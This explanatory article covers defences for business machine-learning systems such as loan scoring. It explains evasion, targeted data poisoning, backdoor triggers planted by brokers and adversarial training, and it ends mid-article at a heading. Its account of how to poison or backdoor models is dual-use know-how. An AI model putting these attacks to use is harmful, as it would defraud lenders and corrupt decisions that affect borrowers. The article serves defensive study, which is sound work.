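# Robust optimisation and training-data auditing as defences for machine learning in business

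## What can an attacker change, and which defence answers which attack?

Robust optimisation and training-data auditing are two ways to protect a machine-learning system from people who feed it dishonest data. In robust optimisation, the developer picks the model with the best worst-case result over a stated set of changes to the training data, instead of the one with the best average result on the data as given. In a training-data audit, someone looks for manipulation by checking where the records came from, what they contain or how they affected the model. Researchers tried most of these methods on images first. Businesses more often hold tables of customers, payments and loans, and the people who supply the entries may gain if the model errs. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 57% of the financial firms in its survey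 were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, and 54% for credit risk modelling.

Take a lender that makes personal loans online. It keeps a table of 100,000 past loans, one row each, with columns for income, occupation, existing debt, loan amount and stated purpose. A last column, the label, records whether the borrower repaid. From this table the lender builds a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it that turns a new applicant's row into a probability of default. Training is the search for the settings of those numbers that best fit the past loans. "Best" needs a measure, and that measure is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model put a 10% chance on default and the borrower defaulted, the loss on that row is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. At 60% it would have been about 0.5. Training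 then makes the average over all n rows as small as it can:

average loss = (1/n) × [loss(row 1) + loss(row 2) + … + loss(row n)]

That sum doesn't depend on who supplied each row, so a loan invented by a dishonest broker counts as much as a real one.

Before relying on the model, the lender checks it on test data, which are past loans kept out of training. The model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test cases it gets right. The lender then scores new applicants and retrains the model every quarter on a growing table of loans. Some of the new records come from its own books, and others come from brokers who bring in applicants and smaller lenders who pool their loan histories. The lender cannot verify the honesty or computer security of all these partners, so they are untrusted sources.

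### Attacks on the application and attacks on the records

The US standards institute NIST (2025) divides attacks on machine learning into those made during a model's training and those made once it is in use. For the lender, a false loan history is an attack of the first kind and a false application is one of the second.

An applicant who wants a better score can change what goes into the finished model. An input that someone has altered on purpose to make a trained model err is an adversarial input, and submitting one is evasion. The applicant may lie about income, or make small changes to several fields that a loan officer would think trivial but that together get the application approved. Applicants can choose what they put on the form, but they can't edit the credit bureau's file. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) applied this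 limit in tests on loans from the platform Lending Club, letting the simulated attacker alter only the features that an applicant can really change. This represents the lender's problem more accurately than an attack that may alter every column.

Real attackers often use crude methods to evade detection. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. ID.me, an identity-checking service used by several US state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks and some with deepfakes.

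In data poisoning, the attacker adds, changes or relabels training records so that the model trained on them misbehaves. The attacker may want any of several results, some much easier to notice than others.

General degradation makes the model worse for everybody. Suppose an intruder gets into a partner's system and swaps "repaid" and "defaulted" on a large part of the loan histories the partner sends. The next quarter's model misjudges good and bad borrowers alike. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists a similar case in fraud detection, where corrupted labels lead to higher losses from misclassified fraud. A firm is most likely to notice this kind of poisoning. According to NIST, ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it, and simple label-swapping may need a large percentage of the records to work.

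In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make errors on chosen cases and otherwise work as before. For example, a broker whose clients are mostly self-employed drivers in one town might add invented histories of such drivers repaying in full to a lender's training data. If these drivers make up 0.5% of the lender's applicants, a model that misjudged every one of them would lose at most half a percentage point of overall accuracy, which is easy to mistake for normal variation between quarters. The attack also needs fewer false records when the group is smaller.

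A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the lender's table, the trigger might be an unusual loan amount together with a rarely stated purpose. The poisoned histories pair that combination with full repayment, and the model learns the association. Months later, an applicant who enters the same combination gets a loan that the rest of the form would not have justified. Test accuracy gives little warning, because honest test loans hardly ever contain the trigger. If the lender draws its test data from the same pool as its training data, any poisoned rows in the test set also carry the false label, so the model's prediction is marked correct when it matches that label.

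Retraining on outside data leaves a model open to poisoning after deployment. The real poisoning cases NIST describes all involved systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter at about the same time, and the malware-classification service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers prepared their material after the system was already running and relied on the next update to include it. Zeng and colleagues describe a slower variant for credit and fraud models, in which manipulation over successive retrainings gradually shifts the boundary between approval and refusal. A lender that compares each quarter's model only with the previous quarter's could miss the change.

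### What the attacker knows

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so security researchers begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) use the same three categories in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and point out that cost belongs there too, because nobody mounts an attack that costs more than it brings in. For the lender, a threat model might state that a broker supplies 2% of the training rows, sees the decisions on the applications it forwards, does not know the model's formula, and wants its own clients approved.

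NIST distinguishes attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has the model, its settings and its training data, and can calculate which change to an application moves the score most. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They may know, for instance, what kind of model the lender uses and have similar data, but lack the trained model itself.

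An attacker who can only query the model is in a weaker position than one with full knowledge of it, but less so than one might expect, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find a working adversarial input. The attacker can also avoid this search by training a substitute model on similar data, using full knowledge of the substitute to work out an attack, and trying the result on the real target. Such attacks often carry over because different models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries. The lender's exposure to repeated queries depends largely on how it takes applications. Submitting a thousand full applications with identity checks would be slow and conspicuous, but an attacker could quickly and discreetly make a thousand tries at an anonymous "see your rate" calculator, if it runs the same model.

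Testing a defence against an attacker who has the lender's model file covers the worst case, though few outsiders will ever hold that file. The worst case includes the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. A defence that works only when the attacker doesn't know about it may fail if an employee changes jobs and reveals it.

Attackers also differ in how much control they have over labels. An applicant who gets a loan later becomes a row in the training table and has chosen much of what that row contains, but the label comes from the lender's own payment ledger, so the borrower can only get a "repaid" label by repaying. A partner that sends finished loan histories controls both the row and the label and can invent borrowers at almost no cost, which makes it a much more dangerous source of poisoning. A backdoor requires more, because someone must plant the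 trigger in the training records and someone must later submit an application that contains it, and a broker is well placed to do both.

### Matching defences to attacks

The following table covers two kinds of robust optimisation and two kinds of training-data audit. Adversarial training applies robust optimisation to altered inputs. The developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the altered inputs this produces. Training methods that tolerate bad records apply the same worst-case reasoning to the training data, for example by leaving the worst-fitting rows out of the loss, or by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. Of the two audits, provenance checks examine the record of a dataset's origin and of every change made to it, and content inspection searches the rows for signs of tampering. The marks in the table show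 which attacks each defence is designed to stop, and mostly follow the mitigations that NIST lists for each attack.

| Attack on the lender | Adversarial training | Training that tolerates bad records | Provenance checks | Content inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered application (evasion) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Poisoning: general degradation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning: targeted errors | No | In part | Yes | In part |
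| Poisoning: backdoor | No | Yes, up to a limited number of bad rows | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor already inside a bought-in model | No | No | Yes, if they cover the model's own history | Only if it extends to the model itself |

A "yes" means that a defence is meant to address an attack, not that it will succeed. NIST considers targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and researchers have proved an impossibility result for poisoning aimed at a whole group of people, like the drivers above. Content inspection works better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large part of the data than when the attack is small and careful. Comparing the columns can still help a firm with a limited budget choose its defences. A lender that buys adversarial training alone has covered only the first row. Auditing partners' files, however carefully, does nothing about an applicant who slightly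 misstates figures on a form.

### How exposed firms are

The most direct evidence on which of these rows apply to real firms is more than three years old. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, asking who could access their training data, query their models, see the outputs or obtain the model itself.

A firm can close its training data to outsiders and still fill it from the internet. In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% said that it was public. Among those whose data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public sources, while about 42% used some (the sum of the shares that the survey lists). In one in ten of these closed datasets, more than three quarters of the data came from public sources. An attacker could poison such a dataset by tampering with the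 source, without breaking into the firm's database.

Third-party models were also common, and almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned one, meaning they trained it further on their own data. A backdoor could therefore arrive with the model and never pass through the firm's own records.

For evasion, only 4.1% of respondents ran systems where an outsider had the model and could submit inputs to it. When Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement that the attacker have the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. Firms tended towards extremes in the number of queries they allowed: 36.5% allowed none, about 15% allowed fewer than a hundred, and about 15% set no limit.

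The lender belongs with the 34.6%, since strangers can apply and learn the decision but cannot access the formula. The survey probably understates the poisoning risk for a firm that, like the lender, pools records with others. Respondents estimated how much data they took from public sources, and those estimates would leave out partners' loan histories, which are not public. The answers are also self-reported, 70 of the 271 respondents completed only part of the questionnaire, the sample leans towards Europe and North America, and just 4.8% worked in finance or insurance. The reported margin of error is around 6%, which is large enough to make the smallest percentages uncertain.

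Grosse and colleagues also compared the survey results with the contamination rates (the share of training records that an attacker controls) that researchers had assumed. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an existing review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the share was higher. Of the 32 backdoor papers, 20 used the same range. But fewer than 10.7% of respondents drew between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. Firms tended to take none, a little or a great deal. The public share is also only an upper limit on what an attacker could alter, because one attacker would rarely control every public source that a firm uses.

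The old assumption is hard to meet in the lender's case. A contamination rate of 10% means 10,000 false loans in a table of 100,000. The broker with 2% of the rows supplies 2,000, so it would have to send five times its normal volume, all of it invented, and somebody would surely question the increase.

The lender may still be at risk. By the survey's figures, an attack that needs to alter 5% of the data would be conceivable at about 41% of the respondents' firms, and some attacks need far less. *CatBack* (2025) describes experiments that planted backdoors in models of tabular data, including XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. On one dataset, with 1% of the training records poisoned, the trigger worked about 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean data was about 85%, much the same as with 10% poisoned. For the lender, 1% is 1,000 rows, half of what the broker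 already sends. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from insurance, suggests that altering the data of a single branch could be enough. It also notes that the attack may fail if the poisoned rows depend on one feature value, such as a particular city, and the firm happens to drop that value when it prepares the data.

No later survey seems to have put the same questions to a comparable group. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) heard from 12 professionals, too few to estimate how common anything is, and recruited some of them at a conference in 2023. In a much larger poll, covered in Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), 26% of security managers reported data poisoning at their organisations, but a company that sells compliance software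 commissioned the poll.

Newer evidence suggests that third-party models are, if anything, a bigger concern than the 2023 evidence indicated. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that a third of AI uses in the sector were third-party implementations. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2026 survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few companies train. A lender would seldom use one of these to score loans from a table, but it might well use one to read payslips or answer customers. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models from the sharing site Hugging Face into code repositories, software packages and working applications. A security database had already flagged all of these models as vulnerable,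 some for hidden backdoors and others for file formats that are unsafe to load. The study found no evidence that anyone adopting the models had verified their provenance.

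## How does robust optimisation make a model resist altered inputs?

In ordinary training, the lender minimises an average loss that depends only on the rows as they stand in its table. Two models can have the same average loss even though one of them reverses its decision when an applicant shaves a little off a debt figure and the other doesn't. Robust optimisation brings that difference into the objective. For each row, the developer works out the largest loss that any permitted change to the row could cause, and then looks for the model settings that make the average of these largest losses as small as possible:

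robust loss = (1/n) × [worst loss(row 1) + worst loss(row 2) + … + worst loss(row n)]

worst loss(row) = the maximum of loss(row + δ) over all changes δ of size at most ε

Here δ (delta) is a list of changes, one for each feature, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on their size. The label stays the same, because a false figure on a form doesn't alter whether the borrower will repay. Researchers call this a min-max objective because training minimises an average of maximums. If ε is zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average loss. The developer also has to choose how to measure size. The most common rule lets every feature change by up to ε at the same time. Another common rule, L2, limits the straight-line distance between the old row and the new one, so a large change in one feature leaves less room for changes in the rest.

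The idea is much older than deep learning. The statistician Abraham Wald was writing about decisions that minimise the maximum risk by 1945, and operations research later made robust optimisation a field of its own, for planners who must choose before they know the exact costs or demand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard way to think about adversarial inputs to neural networks. They pointed out that existing attacks were attempts to solve the inner maximisation, and that existing methods of training on altered inputs were attempts at the whole problem. (Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same reasoning to the mix of records as a whole.)

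### A linear model by hand

Suppose the lender scores risk from two features, existing debt *a* and income *b*, both scaled from 0 to 1. The risk score is 2a − b, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 scores 0.7, so the lender refuses them, which we'll assume is the right decision.

If the applicant can misstate each feature by up to ε, understating debt lowers the score by up to 2ε and overstating income lowers it by up to another ε, so the largest possible drop is 3ε. With ε = 0.1, the score can fall to 0.4, and the model still refuses the loan. With ε = 0.25, it can fall to −0.05, and the model approves the loan. The decision can change once ε reaches 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

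The 3 is the sum of the two weights with their signs ignored. An attacker can shift any linear score by at most ε times that sum, so the developer can calculate the worst loss directly. Suppose the model converts a score s into a default probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), and this applicant would default. The loss is then 0.40 on the true figures, rising in the worst case to 0.51 at ε = 0.1 and 0.72 at ε = 0.25.

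This is why robust training of a linear model penalises large weights. A rival score of 1.4a also gives this applicant 0.7, but lying can lower it by at most 1.4ε, which leaves 0.35 at ε = 0.25. If the two scores fitted the past loans equally well, ordinary training would favour neither, while robust training would choose 1.4a. Shrinking all the weights in proportion doesn't help. Halving both weights in 2a − b halves both the score and the possible drop, so the decision flips at the same ε as before. Robustness depends on how large the score is compared with the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it helps to cut the weights on features that do little to tell borrowers apart.

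Such cuts can reduce accuracy. Suppose that the average stated time in current job differs by only 0.1 between defaulters and repayers. At ε = 0.1, an applicant who lies can erase that difference, so the robust model will put little or no weight on the feature and will lose the information in honest applicants' answers.

### Searching for the worst case in a neural network

A neural network passes its input through many layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step after each, and no practical formula gives the largest loss within ε. Mądry and colleagues replaced the formula with a search, and their version of adversarial training repeats the following steps:

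1. Take a batch of training inputs and move each one to a random point within ε of where it started.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each feature whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every feature by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
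5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Adjust the model's settings to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, and go on to the next batch.

The search in steps 1 to 5 is called projected gradient descent, or PGD ("projected" refers to step 4). On the lender's linear score, it would simply push debt down and income up until both reached their limits, because the slope is the same everywhere. In a network, the slope varies with the inputs, so the search has to keep recalculating it.

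Mądry and colleagues did much of their work on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255. The researchers set ε at 8 levels, a change that people seldom notice, and searched in seven steps of 2 levels each.

Step 6 treats the altered input as fixed, even though the worst input depends on the model. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but the loss on altered inputs still fell steadily in the experiments.

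If PGD regularly missed much worse alterations than the ones it found, the model would train on the wrong examples. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches won't find anything much worse, though it doesn't rule out an isolated bad point that no gradient leads to.

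Training against a weak search works badly. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a single large step instead of several small ones, the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of alterations that one step produces. They had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on ordinary pictures. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes put every picture in the same class.

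Their CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained model's robust accuracy, the share of test cases a model still gets right under a stated attack, was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Because the same model scored lower when the attack was better at finding harmful alterations, a robust accuracy figure means very little unless the attack is reported with it.

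A claim of robustness means little without the set of permitted changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned image models on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns. The resistance carried over to patterns of a different shape but not to new colours. By the same logic, a lender that trains a model against misstated incomes has no reason to expect protection against a misstated loan purpose.

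### Defences that only hid the gradient

A developer can stop a gradient-based search without making the model any more robust. Suppose the lender rounds debt and income to the nearest tenth before computing 2a − b. A tiny change to either figure now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the inputs. The model would therefore appear highly robust in a test that relied on PGD. But the applicant from before can still get the loan approved by stating a debt of 0.24 and an income of 0.56, which the lender rounds to 0.2 and 0.6, giving a score of −0.2.

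Many published defences worked this way, often without their inventors realising it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were presented as resistant to an attacker who knows the model completely, and seven depended on spoiling the gradient. Some used steps with no usable slope, like the rounding above. Others added randomness at prediction time, or chained so many computations that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

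An adaptive attacker can get around all of these obstacles. When computing the gradient, Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no slope with smooth approximations, and averaged over many draws where the defence was random. Six of the seven defences failed completely, with accuracy of 9% or less when used on their own, and the seventh failed partially. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy in the same tests.

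Athalye and colleagues also list signs of a hidden gradient, which a firm could ask a vendor about before buying a defence. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker who has the model should do at least as well as one who can only query it. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial inputs where the gradient search finds none. Attacks should succeed more often as ε grows, and with no limit on ε they should always succeed. If a defence fails any of these checks, the most likely explanation is that the attack got stuck.

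### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Even careful researchers can overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two faults in ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a bad choice can spoil the search. It also usually follows the gradient of the standard training loss, which can vanish when a model is very confident. For example, multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but the computer may then round the gradient to zero.

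AutoAttack tests a model's robustness with a set of four attacks that leaves the tester no settings to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's outputs rather than gradients, with up to 5,000 queries for each input. AutoAttack runs the four in order, trying each one only on inputs where the earlier attacks failed. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

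Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but did not claim that passing it was enough.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It accepts only models on which the test is reliable, so it excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). If another attack lowers a listed model's robust accuracy further, the leaderboard shows that figure too. In early standings on the RobustBench site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model had 94.78% clean accuracy and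 0.00% robust accuracy. Several published defences had robust accuracy below 2%. The model of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%, slightly below the figure they had reported.

All these figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might break more inputs. Computing the true figure is generally intractable, even for a network with a single layer. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 models against attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Its new search broke 455 test points that the existing suite of attacks had missed, and the suite broke 263 that the new search missed, so testing with either one alone would have overestimated the models' robustness.

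### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated limit. The linear score has one without extra work, since no misstatement below 0.23 per feature can reverse the refusal. Exact proofs take too much computation for large neural networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing how the developer uses the network.

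The developer adds random noise to every feature of the input, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma), and records the network's decision. After many repetitions with fresh noise, the most frequent decision becomes the prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) contains a proof that, if the winning decision has probability p under the noise, then no change of L2 length less than R can alter the outcome of the vote, where

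R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. At p = 0.99 the radius would be 1.16, and at p = 0.6 only 0.13.

The proof relies on the fact that moving the input also moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap and most of the votes stay the same. In the worst case, a move of length r lowers the winning probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to about 75%, and it takes a move of 0.64 to lower it to 50%, where the original answer is no longer guaranteed to win. The bound is tight, so no proof could certify a larger radius from p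 alone.

The lender's linear score can be used to check the formula. With noise of σ = 0.5 on both features, the applicant is still refused about 73% of the time, which gives a radius of 0.31. This equals the straight-line distance from the applicant's figures to the line 2a = b, where the decision changes.

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) points out that the developer cannot know p exactly, because nobody can try every possible noisy copy. The developer instead estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, p is at least about 0.87 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56. The certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, and producing it takes 1,000 runs of the model. If the lower limit falls below one half, the standard procedure abstains and certifies nothing, as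 *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes. Adding more noise would widen the radius for a given p, but it also makes inputs harder to recognise, which lowers p.

According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), smoothing made certificates feasible for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where other methods had been intractable. The guarantees are still modest. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing every one by 8 levels out of 255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. A certified radius of 0.64 allows every value to change by only about 3 levels. A certified prediction can also be wrong, for example when a lender refuses an applicant it should have accepted.

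### The price in accuracy and computation

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how an ordinary model would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, matching nearly all of them with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

| Test and permitted change | Robust models | Mean loss of clean accuracy against matched models | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy |
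|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance up to 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, each colour value up to 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, each colour value up to 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-100, each colour value up to 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |

These averages are approximate. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the models, and compared about half of the robust models with a related architecture, not an identical one. With exact matches only, the mean losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The averages also include early, less accurate work. Robust CIFAR-10 models from 2020 had a mean clean accuracy of 84.56%, compared with 91.42% for those from 2024.

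The best CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit misclassifies about 6% of unaltered pictures, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 18%. The model dates from 2024. In July 2026, Bunzel found no models of any kind in RobustBench from after 2024, so nobody had beaten it on that leaderboard for about two years.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct comparison because it changes only the training method. It compares several ways of training ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the network reached 94.85% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under AutoAttack, and each pass through the data took 3 seconds. Adversarial training with PGD lowered clean accuracy to 83.83% but raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.34%, and each pass took 30 seconds.

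Zhang and colleagues also tried training a model on random noise instead, which took no extra time and kept clean accuracy at 94.17%. When pictures it classified correctly were randomly altered within the usual limit, the model still classified about 99% of the altered versions correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%. So a vendor who tests a model with random errors learns almost nothing about how it would perform against an attacker who chooses the errors. The adversarially trained model also did slightly better on the random noise.

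Most of the extra time goes on the inner search, since every search step needs its own pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an update with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. One-step training would avoid most of this extra computation if developers could make it reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong fast method collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Training with a multi-step search still did better, but it took several times as much computation.

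Robust accuracy improves only slowly with more computing power. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million computer-generated pictures, which took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. From the trend across their models, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top AI chips of the time.

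### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about whether better methods could remove the loss of accuracy. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the trade-off would remain even with perfect training. The time-in-job feature shows how this can happen. If a feature helps to predict default but applicants can easily fake it, a model that uses it will be more accurate on honest forms and easier to fool with dishonest ones. Because this conflict is in the data, no training method can remove it.

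Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that the conflict comes partly from how researchers define robustness. The usual definition requires the prediction to stay the same everywhere within ε, even where the right answer changes. Bartoldson and colleagues found something similar in a small study. They showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked pictures no longer fitted their original labels. A model marked wrong on such a picture may be giving the same answer as a person would.

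By that estimate, about 90% of the attacked pictures still fit their labels, while the best model classifies 75% correctly. So at least on CIFAR-10, much of the remaining shortfall in robust accuracy seems to come from current training methods and models, and the inherent conflict can explain only part of it. The estimate doesn't show how much of the lost clean accuracy developers could recover. The inherent conflict would explain more of the shortfall with a larger ε or in a task with many easily faked features.

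For now, making a model robust still usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, known as clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a method that raised one network's accuracy against the worst of several attacks by about 5 points, but with a modest drop in clean accuracy, which the paper describes as a common trade-off. Nearly all the robust models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary counterpart had lower clean accuracy than that counterpart, and the largest gain was 0.4 points.

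## Does adversarial training work on the tables of records that firms use?

Researchers usually test adversarial training on photographs, whose colour values share one scale and can each change independently. The fields in a loan application use different scales, and some can't change without others, so a lender can't assume that the method, or the usual way of testing it, will work on loan data.

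The features have different units. Income is in dollars, debt may be a share of income, and purpose is a category. Developers usually rescale each number to run from 0 to 1 so that one ε covers them all, but the meaning of ε then depends on the most extreme rows. In the Lending Club data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, the mean income is about $74,000 and the highest is $8.7 million. If a developer kept that highest row, an ε of 0.1 would let every applicant add about $870,000 to their income. (The researchers filtered out implausible values before scaling.)

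A category, such as a loan's purpose, cannot change by a small amount. Developers typically turn it into a set of yes/no columns, exactly one of which holds a 1, so a record with 0.5 under "car" and 0.5 under "wedding" does not describe a possible loan.

The features also obey rules. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year has a monthly instalment of $332. An attack that lowers the instalment to $300 without changing the amount, term or rate produces an impossible loan. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues sort such rules into four kinds: which features the attacker can change, what range each must stay in, what type of value it holds, and how it relates to other features. An example of the last kind is that an applicant can't have more open credit accounts than accounts in total.

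The lender computes some features itself, such as the instalment or a credit grade. An applicant who overstates their income therefore also lowers their debt-to-income ratio, perhaps without knowing that the model uses it. Some false statements are also much harder to make than others.

### What an attack costs and what it earns

For photographs, researchers limit the size of a change so that people won't notice it. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that for tables the limit should be money. In their cost-bounded threat model, each change has a price, the prices add up, and the attacker can make any set of changes that fits a fixed budget. In their utility-bounded threat model, the attacker also looks at the gain, and goes ahead only if

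gain − cost ≥ τ

where τ (tau) is the smallest profit that makes the attack worthwhile. This gives each application its own budget, equal to the gain minus τ.

Kireev and colleagues assumed prices for changes to a set of home-loan applications: $10 for a new phone number, $100 for temporarily putting a car in the applicant's name and $1,000 for a forged diploma. Suppose an applicant who never means to repay needs both the car and the diploma to get approved, which costs $1,100. They would lose $600 on a $500 loan and make $3,900 on a $5,000 loan. A lender that trains against a budget of $1,000 leaves the larger loan exposed. If it trains against $1,100 for everybody, it gives up accuracy to prevent an unprofitable attack on small loans. With τ at zero, the utility-bounded model sets the budget at $500 for the small loan and $5,000 for the large one.

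The price of a change need not be proportional to its size. Some people improve their credit score by paying to share the account of someone with a better one. Kireev and colleagues assumed that each such deal costs $10,000 and halves the distance to the top score of 1, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 costs as much as going from 0.50 to 0.75. If the lender underestimates these prices, the protection still holds, because real attacks cost more than the ones it trained against.

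The training is PGD-based adversarial training with a cap on the total cost of the changes. One test used about 600,000 card transactions, in which a fraudster could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20. The attack could make an undefended TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, misclassify nearly every transaction, at an average profit of $125. After cost-bounded training, attackers did well only if they spent more than the cap assumed in training.

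A simpler defence is to drop every feature that an attacker can change. On the card data, this lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. Adversarial training against an attacker with $30 to spend, enough to make all three changes at once, lowered accuracy so much that dropping the features was the better choice. On a dataset of Twitter bots, dropping them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. On the home loans, where applicants could change 28 of the 33 features, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing. A firm should try dropping the features first, and use adversarial training only if it works better.

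Misjudging the attacker's motives can also weaken the defence. On the home loans, cost-bounded training did little against attackers who sought profit, and at some settings it increased what they earned. Utility-bounded training helped against both kinds of attacker. Even when designed to stop only attacks worth $1 million or more, it reduced the attack's success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. When fraudsters could also alter the transaction amount, and so their own gain, it still helped, but stricter training did not reliably help more.

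### Why attacks that ignore the rules mislead

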